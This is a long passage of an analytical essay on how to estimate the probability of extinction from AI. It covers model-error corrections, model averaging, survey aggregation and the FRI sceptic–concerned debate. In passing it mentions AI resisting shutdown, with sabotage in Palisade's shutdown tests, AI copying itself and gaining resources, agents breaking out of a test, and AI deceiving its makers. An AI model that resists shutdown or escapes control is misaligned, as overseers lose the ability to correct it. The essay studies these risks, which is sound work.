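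A forecaster can sometimes get around this too, by studying the total itself. Demographers project population from birth and death rates without modelling each family's decisions, and this works as long as the rates change slowly. For the same reason, food and energy per person would be useful warning signs of absolute disempowerment, because people would be in trouble if both were falling, no matter who was using the rest.

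Relative disempowerment is harder to measure this way, because someone has to decide which resources belong to people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. They also mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Suppose world spending in 2100 looks like this:

| Who spends the money | Share of world spending |
|---|---|
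| People who make their own choices | 15% |
| People whose AI assistants choose for them | 15% |
| Companies that people own and AI runs | 40% |
| AI systems that own themselves | 30% |

People have 70% of the spending if we go by legal ownership, 30% if we assign the companies to AI, and 15% if we count only the choices people make themselves. A forecast that people will keep most of the world's resources is true by the first measure and false by the other two.

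Legal ownership is the easiest of these to look up, but it may protect people poorly. Kulveit and colleagues repeat the example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners of a company run by AI might likewise collect dividends for years without being able to change what the company does.

Wages can also be a misleading measure of human influence. Tomašev and colleagues expect some networks to include people, who might do narrow jobs such as physical work while the AI systems set the goals. Their pay would count as labor income, so labor's share of GDP could stay high even after people had stopped making important decisions.

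As one remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors. These delegates raise the same difficulty as the president who signs every law that AI drafts. If a delegate votes with its owner's shares and the owner never overrules it, those votes could count as either human or AI influence.

Counting living people avoids most of these difficulties, since the number of people doesn't change when a company merges with its AI systems. This method fails only if people themselves merge with machines, because then someone has to decide which of them to count.

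## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A population forecast avoids the problem of counting AI agents, but it still comes from a model that may be wrong. Carlsmith's six steps and the reasoning behind any other p(doom) may be wrong too. One response is to keep the estimate and adjust it for the chance of a mistake.

### Correcting an estimate for possible error

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and these cases don't overlap, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get

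P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

Allowing for model error can raise or lower an estimate. If a model gives a risk of one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong and the risk is 5% if it is, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000. If a model gives a risk of 90%, but has a 30% chance of being wrong and the risk is 20% if it is, the total is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%.

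Both results depend on P(X|not A), which neither model can supply. The table changes only that number.

| Risk if the model is wrong | Model says one in a million, 1% chance of error | Model says 90%, 30% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 64.5% |
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 78% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 93% |

The top and bottom rows give the lowest and highest possible answers. Someone who refuses to guess P(X|not A) can still say that the second risk is between 63% and 93%, which is enough for many decisions, but can say only that the first is between one in a million and one in a hundred.

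### Where the two extra numbers come from

As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. The share with serious mistakes is higher, since many such mistakes never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also split an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. In 1954, for example, American scientists predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

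P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate, partly because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Physicists calculated that an American particle collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if it hadn't survived, nobody would have been here to observe that. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

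Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to worry about black holes the machine might create. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, which would let planets and stars stop them easily, so natural ones would already have done damage if they were dangerous. If both arguments failed, the survival of certain old stars would still rule out any dangerous kind. If each of three independent arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. A 0.1% chance of a shared mistake would raise that to about one in a thousand.

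A sceptic might object that this method makes everything look dangerous, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says worries about tiny probabilities don't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but that reply won't persuade someone who rejects those claims. The better answer is that people can describe ways building AI might kill everyone, but not ways dropping a pencil might.

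For AI, the chance of a flawed argument is much greater than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues say their correction hardly changes an estimate that is already moderately high (from 10% to 10.001%, in their example), but that is true only if flaws are rare. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's 5% estimate rests on a bad description of the future. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 3.8%, and if it is 20%, the overall estimate rises to 9.5%. This risk, P(X|not A), is a second p(doom) that covers all the futures his six steps describe badly, and we have even less to base it on.

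### When a nearly correct model fails

We might hope that a model doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it is close. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use an imaginary fish pond to show how this can fail. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that the share a week later will be 4r(1 − r). The true rule is

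0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

Over a single week, the two rules never differ by more than about 0.5 percentage points. For example, if the pond is 85.3% full, the model predicts that it will be 50.0% full next week, and the true figure is 49.5%.

The forecaster can't count the fish exactly, so he runs the model from 1,024 slightly different starting values and uses the results to assign probabilities. Four weeks ahead, his probabilities are close to those from the true rule. Eight weeks ahead, the two sets of probabilities hardly overlap, and he assigns a very low probability to what actually happens. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test with 2,048 random starting conditions. The eight-week forecasts were about right in only a quarter of cases, and almost half were as bad as the first example.

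Even the four-week forecasts are risky to bet on. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino that set its odds from them, with nine gamblers who followed simple rules and knew nothing the casino didn't. They ran 2,048 such casinos, each with £1 million. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted more than about 40 rounds.

This mistake is structural model error, a difference in form between a model and the system it describes. It is harder to allow for than an inaccurate fish count, because trying a range of starting values won't correct the rule. In nonlinear models, which include most climate models, effects aren't proportional to causes. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes predictions with such a model should have to show that small errors in its form won't ruin the predictions.

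The casino did survive when it stopped offering long odds. Under one version of this policy, it treated every event as at least 20% likely. If the model gave 95% to one outcome and 5% to the alternative, the casino used 95% and 20%, which add up to 115% and so aren't ordinary probabilities. Methods that use ranges of probability also don't require one exact number. Ord's correction also sets a lower limit on estimates, since P(X) can't be less than P(X|not A) × P(not A).

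### The reply from defenders of climate models

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that a small change to a model can have a large effect, but deny that this is normal. About a week before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, a European weather model predicted the landfall very accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. But climate scientists who adjust their models usually find that small changes make little difference.

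The dispute is partly about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behavior intact. Frigg and colleagues argue that complicated systems often lack this property. Nabergall and colleagues reply that the standard is extremely strict, and that a system can fail it because of a single nearby equation. Failing it doesn't show that most nearby equations would give different predictions, or that any differences would be large. The solar system fails the test, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very well.

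Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and maintain that structural error sets a limit in principle on probability forecasts from unstable models. But we can't tell from such a limit how soon a forecast will fail or how badly. In their original paper, Frigg and colleagues also acknowledged that they had plausible arguments, but no proof, that probabilities from slightly different models would diverge in general. Nabergall and colleagues therefore seem right that we have to test each model. The pond example is still a good reason not to assume that a nearly correct model must give nearly correct probabilities.

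### How much carries over to AI

Nobody can test a model of extinction every day, as weather forecasters can test theirs, so the advice to judge each case on the evidence is little help with extinction. The errors in models of AI's future are probably not small either. Frigg's forecaster had nearly the right rule and tracked the right variable, whereas people who forecast AI disagree about which variables and agents to include. Nabergall and colleagues agree that adding a missing process can transform a prediction. For example, no adjustment to the starting conditions of an older atmospheric model would have produced the ozone hole, because the model lacked the chemistry that causes it.

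A small difference in a model's form could matter a great deal if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI capability, x, starts at 1 on some scale. In one model, x grows at 0.693x per year, so it doubles annually. In the other, it grows at 0.693x^1.1 per year, because better AI makes further progress slightly faster.

| Years from now | No speed-up | Slight speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 |
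| 5 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 135,000 |

In the second model, x becomes infinite after about 14 years, so something the model leaves out would have to slow its growth. After one year the two models differ by less than 3%, which would be hard to detect. After five years the difference would be obvious, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose a policy now.

Long-run averages can be easier to predict than particular events. In the pond, the two sets of probabilities started to look alike again after 16 weeks, because both rules produce a similar mix of full and empty ponds over time. An earlier draft of *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017) makes a related point about climate projections, which don't depend on today's exact weather because they concern how average conditions respond to changes such as rising emissions. Focusing on averages may also help with forecasts of energy use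 or economic growth, but not of extinction, which can happen only once and so has no long-run average.

*Escape from model land*, by Thompson and Smith, recommends basing decisions on our best estimate of real-world quantities, not on what is optimal inside an imperfect model. So a forecaster who gets 5% from a model of AI futures still has to consider what the model leaves out before adopting 5% as their own credence.

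### Averaging several models

Someone who doesn't know which model is right can use several. In Bayesian model averaging, each model starts with a weight equal to the probability that it is the true one. The weights then change with the evidence. If D is the evidence and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models,

P(X|D) = Σ P(X|Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ|D),

where P(Mₖ|D) is proportional to the model's original weight multiplied by P(D|Mₖ), the probability it gave to the evidence.

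Suppose two models of AI start with equal weights. One gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other gives 40%. If new evidence is three times as likely under the second model, the weights become 25% and 75%. The weighted average chance of catastrophe is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 40%, or 30.5%.

The weights add up to 100%, which amounts to assuming that one of the listed models is true. If none is, more data can shift nearly all the weight to a wrong model. For example, a bent coin might land heads 60% of the time, while the only two models put the chance of heads at 50% and 75%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the evidence favors the 50% model by about 30 to 1, because it is the less inaccurate of the two. The averaged forecast of heads on the next toss is then 50.8%. With more tosses, the forecast moves closer to 50% and further from the true 60%.

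A method called stacking handles this case better. It chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate, rather than trying to identify the true model. It usually finds these weights by testing the models on data they weren't fitted to. For the coin, it would give the first model 60% of the weight and the second 40%, because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%.

Stacking also has limits. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, no mixture of the two models could give heads more than a 75% chance. Stacking also needs many settled forecasts to find the weights. It could combine models that predict AI's scores on next year's tests, but the other half of a p(doom) can't be tested against past cases, because there are none of extinction by AI or of superhuman AI that people successfully controlled.

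Frigg and colleagues object to averaging over every possible model as a way to avoid missing the true one, because "all models" isn't a well-defined set. Even if it were, it would be infinite, and there may be no neutral way to weight its members. Bertrand's puzzle about random chords raised the same difficulty with neutral weighting.

### Making room for models nobody has thought of

In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which also produces heat. Averaging his estimate with others based on the same physics would have repeated the mistake. He could have allowed for the mistake only by including a catch-all hypothesis that none of the models he had thought of was right.

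If c is the probability of the catch-all, the formula becomes

P(X) = (1 − c) × (average over the listed models) + c × P(X|catch-all).

This is Ord's correction again, with A now meaning that one of the listed models is right. If the listed models give an average risk of 30.5% and the catch-all has a 20% chance of being right, the total risk lies between 24.4% and 44.4%. Narrowing that range requires an estimate of the risk under models nobody has described.

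The catch-all also causes trouble when new evidence arrives. Suppose each of the two AI models starts with a weight of 40% and the catch-all with 20%. Then something happens that had a probability of 1% under one model and 3% under the other. To update the weights, we also need its probability if neither model is right, which nobody can calculate because the catch-all makes no predictions. If that probability is 0.1%, the catch-all's weight falls from 20% to about 1%. If it is 10%, the weight rises to about 56%.

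The AI Futures Project faced much the same problem in November 2026, when it inferred a speed-up that its own model had given less than a 4% chance. The surprise was a reason to put more weight on the catch-all, but there was no formula for how much more.

The usual compromise is to estimate c from how often similar models have failed, and to estimate the missing risk from a rough reference class. This is sensible, and it keeps a model's extreme probability from pushing the overall estimate close to 0% or 100%. But it brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

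### How one survey produced both 1.6% and 17%

In 2022 a health economist named Bates entered an essay contest with a calculation that seemed to show that AI risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps, assumed that advanced AI would arrive, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Bates then simulated 5,000 estimates, each time picking a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half the results were below 3%. The headline figure was 1.6%, and Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

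*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces the effect and explains why it is an illusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance, so that the risk is 25%. Now suppose we think the chance of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal probability. The median has fallen to 9%, but the mean is still 25%. If we faced many such situations, about a quarter of them would end in catastrophe.

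In general, for two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, measures how far x and y tend to be high or low together. If it is zero, the mean of the product depends only on the two means, however uncertain we are about x and y. In the article's version of Carlsmith's model, adding uncertainty moved the median from 5% to about 0.75% and left the mean almost unchanged.

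The illusion reverses when we describe the same kind of problem in terms of survival. Suppose people survive only if two things go right, each with a 50% chance. The risk is 75%. If we are again unsure whether each chance is 10% or 90%, the median risk rises to 91%, while the mean stays at 75%. Being less sure about the steps can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the median is a bad guide here.

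Bates borrowed the method from work on why we haven't found alien civilizations, where the effect is real. Suppose a coin toss decided whether our galaxy would contain ten billion other civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The chance that we are alone depends on how often the number falls below one, so the shape of the distribution matters. In Carlsmith's calculation, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the mean gives the overall probability.

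Bates's 1.6% was a geometric mean of odds, not a median. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the odds of all n estimates, take the nth root and convert back to a probability. For estimates of 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, compared with an ordinary average of 25.5%. Defenders of the geometric mean say that it has outperformed the ordinary average on large sets of everyday forecasts. It also gives more weight to very small estimates. If the 1% estimate had been 0.01%, the ordinary average would have fallen only to about 25%, while the geometric mean would have fallen to about 1%.

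Whether to use the geometric mean or the ordinary average depends on what the estimates represent. If two colleagues with similar information give different answers, the geometric mean may be a good way to pool them. But if we think a model giving 1% and a model giving 50% are equally likely to be right, only the ordinary average is consistent with our beliefs. Bates treated the simulated results as different worlds we might live in, which calls for the ordinary average.

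Picking a different person's answer for each step can also change the average. Suppose one respondent gives every step 20% and another gives every step 95%. Over six steps, their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If we choose between their answers at random at each step, the average falls to 3.6%. Most of the resulting combinations are views that neither person holds. The table shows how much mixing answers affected the results of Bates's survey.

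| How Bates combined the answers | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person's answer for each step | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All four figures come from the same 42 people. The 17.3% is closest to Bayesian model averaging, because each person's answers count as one model and all the models have equal weight. It is still only as good as the respondents' guesses. Bates was right that the spread is worth studying, because it shows which steps people disagree about most and how far new evidence might change their estimates.

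### The shortage of models to combine

*A Model-based Approach* was meant to combine several accounts of AI risk in one program, but Carlsmith's was the only detailed one it included. The article says that, by some counts, there are about five partly overlapping views of how AI could cause a catastrophe, many of them built on incompatible concepts. Counting the arguments for a position doesn't help, because those arguments often share assumptions. Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report left questions blank because they didn't accept his way of dividing up the problem.

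Averaging models also requires each one to give a probability for the same event. Participants in a workshop on the program found that Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage fitted badly with futures in which AI gains power legally or through quiet manipulation. They also couldn't easily convert forecasts of AGI into forecasts of the planning systems he describes, because those systems might arrive earlier or later than AGI.

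The program lets users decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's steps, each reviewer, and rougher comparisons such as the record of past predictions of doom. This makes it easy to see which assumptions change the result. But people with different frameworks will choose different weights, and the program provides no way to determine who is right.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds similar gaps and describes the modeling of AI risk as still in its infancy. Most published work measures what AI systems can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate, and few scenarios follow the whole path from a dangerous ability to harm. Attempts to quantify the risk also tend to neglect how the probability of one event depends on another. In Bates's survey, the treatment of that dependence nearly halved the ordinary average.

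Models of when AGI will arrive are more developed, but they also lack testing. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check calibration against, and that nobody has independently validated the most influential models. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can use stacking to find the best weights for these models.

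Sarma and colleagues find it encouraging that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. In the surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. They call the methods independent, but this is probably too generous, because the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets follow the same AI news, and many have read the same models. The agreement between the methods is some evidence that AGI will come sooner than people used to think, but weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

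Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders challenge the main assumptions of these models, check how much the results depend on them, and compare the predictions with what happens. Forecasters could do this now for quantities such as computing power and the length of the tasks AI can complete, and within a few years they could start weighting the models by their accuracy. Those weights would improve estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but they would do little to improve estimates of the chance of extinction once it does.

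## When evidence cannot decide between rival frameworks

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence won't lead people who give different weights to models of AI to agree on p(doom), the probability of extinction by AI, at least not in time to help. The author calls a probability canonical if reasonable frameworks agree on it. The chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and the measurements bear directly on the answer. The author says p(doom) isn't canonical, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't make it so.

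### From concepts to starting odds

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. One way to make this preference exact is to write each theory as a computer program and halve its starting probability for every extra bit of length. But the length depends on the programming language, so a theory that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command might take a page in another.

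The author treats frameworks as languages of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway if we do nothing. Yudkowsky mocked this reasoning in a parable called the "Asteroid of Immortality". If someone's basic concepts are about AI systems with the wrong goals, a story in which AI deceives its makers and kills them is short. If they are about patients, treatments and institutions, a good outcome may be the short story and deception may need a long explanation. (Bostrom himself doesn't commit to a probability. He works out the best timing for every risk from 1% to 99%.)

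The next premise is that models in which AI stays safe and models in which it causes a catastrophe predict the same record so far. A year in which AI doesn't kill everyone fits a safe model, but it also fits a model in which the danger comes later. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by how many times as likely the evidence is under one as under the other. If that ratio is close to 1, the odds barely change.

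Suppose a high-risk model gives a 60% chance of catastrophe and a low-risk model gives 2%. The high-risk model is three bits shorter than the low-risk model in one framework, so the odds start at 8:1 in its favor, but it is three bits longer in the other, where the odds start at 1:8.

| Strength of evidence for the high-risk model | Estimate starting from 8:1 | Estimate starting from 1:8 |
|---|---|---|
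| 1 (no evidence either way) | 54% | 8% |
| 2 | 57% | 14% |
| 10 | 59% | 34% |
| 100 | 60% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

Strong evidence brings both frameworks' estimates to about 60%, while weak evidence leaves them far apart. The author argues that adding many moderate models might not shrink the gap, because a change of language makes whole clusters of models simpler or more complicated together, which shifts the average. This is possible, but nobody has written out the two frameworks and measured the effect.

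The disagreement is limited because each language can include a translator for the other. The author cites this limit to show that p(doom) can't be just anything, but the limit is very loose. If the two translators together take 1,000 bits, the starting odds can still differ by a factor of about 10^301.

### Partial identification

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to describe what data can establish without relying on anyone's starting odds. Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey, 800 reply, and 480 of those say yes. Between 48% and 68% of the whole group would say yes, depending on the 200 who didn't reply. Surveying a million people wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them still didn't reply. The true share is partially identified, meaning the data and the stated assumptions limit it to a range that more data of the same kind won't reduce to a point.

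If the evidence about AI has a strength of 1, it does not narrow the range of 2% to 60% in the example above. The author concludes that any single figure in that range reflects the speaker's framework rather than the world.

The range for AI also depends on a judgment about which models to admit. If we add one that gives a 95% risk and fits the record equally well, the range extends to 95%. The survey involves no such judgment, because the share of yes answers among the missing people has to lie between 0% and 100%.

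### When opinions must merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared evidence must eventually bring certain people together. Suppose two people watch the same endless series of events, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Let P and Q be their probabilities. Then both must be certain that, as n grows,

the largest value of |P(A | first n events) − Q(A | first n events)|, over every possible future A,

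shrinks to zero. Their forecasts of everything still to come become almost identical.

The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. Suppose two models make identical predictions about everything before 2100, but one gives a 60% chance of catastrophe in that year and the other gives 2%. Both allow for either outcome, so the theorem's condition holds, but opinions merge only in 2101, when the outcome is already known.

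But the theorem does count against the author's stronger claim that perfect reasoners might stay divided forever. The author cites Nielsen and Stewart, who showed that permanent disagreement is possible when people give zero probability to each other's central mechanisms. In the author's setting, however, each language can express every model a computer can run and gives each one a probability above zero, so both reasoners must expect to agree in the end. Permanent disagreement requires a framework that completely rules out the rival's explanation, and few people who argue about AI are that certain.

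### The same news and opposite conclusions

The same evidence can also lead people with different frameworks to change their risk estimates in opposite directions. The author imagines a company releasing an AI that finds many zero-day exploits, which are security holes unknown to the software's makers. Someone worried about alignment takes this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and raises their estimate of the risk. Someone with Bostrom's framework might see a warning that will push governments to regulate in time, and lower their estimate.

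Updates under both frameworks can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The table shows the probabilities of three hypotheses about AI under each framework, before and after the new evidence.

| Story | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of the news | Worried framework | Hopeful framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is getting out of hand | 60% | 50% | 45% → 75% | 5% → 8% |
| Early scares lead to good rules | 2% | 50% | 5% → 8% | 45% → 75% |
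| AI is still weak and nothing is settled | 20% | 10% | 50% → 17% | 50% → 17% |

The worried side's estimate rises from 37.1% to 48.5% and the hopeful side's falls from 13.9% to 9.8%, even though both sides agree on how likely the news was under each scenario. The news made weak AI less probable, and each side moved most of the probability it took from weak AI to the alternative it already favored.

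Later events can still help us decide between the alternatives. If strict rules within two years have an 80% chance in the hopeful story and a 20% chance in the worried one, two years without strict rules would multiply the odds of the worried story over the hopeful one by 4. News that people interpret in opposite ways often leads to a test like this.

The author instead models the gap between frameworks as a random walk, in which each new observation widens the gap with probability q and otherwise narrows it. In the two-model example, the odds differ by a factor of 64, or six bits. If each observation changes the gap by one bit, closing the gap takes 6/(1 − 2q) observations on average. That is 12 observations if q is 25%, 60 if q is 45%, and 300 if q is 49%. If q is 60%, the chance that the gap ever closes is 9%.

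The author says the delay grows "superexponentially" as q approaches one half, but by this formula it grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q). Nobody has measured q for AI. The frameworks can also agree while a gap in odds remains. In the two-model example, both give 60% when the evidence has strength 1,000, although the odds still differ 64-fold.

### Evidence about algorithms and economies

One reader of the post objected that the everyday world contains plenty of evidence. Aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still use physics to work out what a moon-sized meteor would do to their planet. Similarly, people who argue about AI doom constantly appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and an ideal reasoner could use those facts to settle the dispute.

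The author replied that the aliens know the mechanism, while the two sides of the AI debate disagree about what the mechanism is. Even a lot of data doesn't help unless it favors one side's mechanism over the other's. Successful models also have separable parts, so each side can add its own forecast of the outcome to the same well-tested account of algorithms and economies.

Nearly all of the post's argument depends on the premise that AI is a problem screened from the evidence. The appendix defines such a problem as one where the evidence has a strength near 1, and proves what follows from that definition, but it assumes that AI meets it.

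A thousand years of safe AI would count against many high-risk models, although the author claims it would leave the starting odds unchanged. Suppose the 60% and 2% risks by 2100 both come from constant yearly rates that continue afterwards. Ten quiet years then favor the low-risk model by only 1.13 to 1, but a thousand favor it by about 180,000 to 1. The author's claim holds for a high-risk model only if the danger begins at a threshold that AI hasn't reached. Many worried people believe in such a threshold, so the author is right that a few quiet years shouldn't reassure them much.

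Adding a clause to a model to fit a new event also lowers the model's starting probability. Suppose a low-risk model gave a 10% chance to AI agents banding together to break out of a test, and they do it. Its defenders can add a clause that makes the event unsurprising. But if the clause takes ten bits, the model's starting probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, far more than the tenfold penalty the clause avoids. A model that fits the whole record perfectly may therefore have a very low starting probability. The length of the clause depends on the language used to describe the model, so this reply weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it.

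The reader also suggested that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilizations atom by atom and see how many survive. The author answered that unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the true rules of the world. But physicists largely agree on the rules that atoms follow under ordinary conditions, and both stories about AI are rough descriptions of what those atoms will do. At that level of abstraction, the frameworks might not be rivals. People would then disagree mainly because they can't do the calculation. Forecasters can't do it either, so agreeing on the rules doesn't help them.

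### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines how people with different frameworks expect to respond to evidence. It gives a full account of the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online, and took part in about 35 moderated video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

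The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed their change to the political response to AI that spring rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Beliefs also often change little when scientists with opposing theories work together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists surveyed said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

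The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if the event happened. The table gives the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
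|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment wins broad agreement | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

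Answering the question about evaluators would do the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%. Members of each group would respond most if people like them changed their minds.

The effect is so small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Measuring the effect in percentage points also hides a large change on the sceptics' side. If evaluators did find those abilities, the ratio between the two medians would fall from 250 to 25.

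The table contradicts the premise that the rival frameworks predict the same evidence. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that the evaluators would report a positive finding, and the sceptics gave 1%, so a positive finding would favour the concerned group's framework by 25 to 1. After such a finding, an outsider who had started with even odds between the groups, and who treated each group's medians as one person's beliefs, would give the concerned group's framework a 96% probability. The outsider's estimate of the risk would rise from about 13% to 24%.

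But the sceptics would raise their estimate only to 1%. They could admit they were wrong about what AI would be able to do by 2030 and keep their other reasons for optimism, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone. So the premise that evidence cannot decide between the frameworks is false for the frameworks as wholes, but fairly close to true for the part about extinction.

Some evidence surprises both groups but does little to show which is right. The sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI probably wouldn't solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Problem. By their own estimates, this should barely change how worried the sceptics are and make the concerned group slightly less worried.

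The sabotage in Palisade's shutdown tests and the attack on Hugging Face bear more directly on the dispute, and both fit the concerned group's short-term expectations better than the sceptics'. Neither settles the question about evaluators, because a positive answer requires all three abilities and success outside a laboratory.

People also interpret such events differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, when asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine an alarming case and someone who doesn't will imagine a technicality. Another question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or preserving itself. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the sceptics 14%, yet the median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate if this happened.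 One concerned participant thought it was too easy to demonstrate, and a sceptic thought it would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of change, which people will be able to observe well before 2100.

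### Human frameworks and formal languages

The author argues that if a perfect reasoner can't escape its starting language, people can't escape their frameworks either. This isn't a claim that anyone's brain compares the lengths of computer programs. However, people can borrow a concept from an opponent in the middle of a conversation, which a perfect reasoner stuck with one language can't do.

Translating between human frameworks also seems to take little information, since the participants could explain each other's arguments in a few sentences. Their final estimates of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 208 in odds, which is less than eight bits, the space a computer uses to store one letter. A small difference in starting assumptions could therefore produce the whole disagreement, and the enormous gaps that the mathematics allows don't help to explain it.

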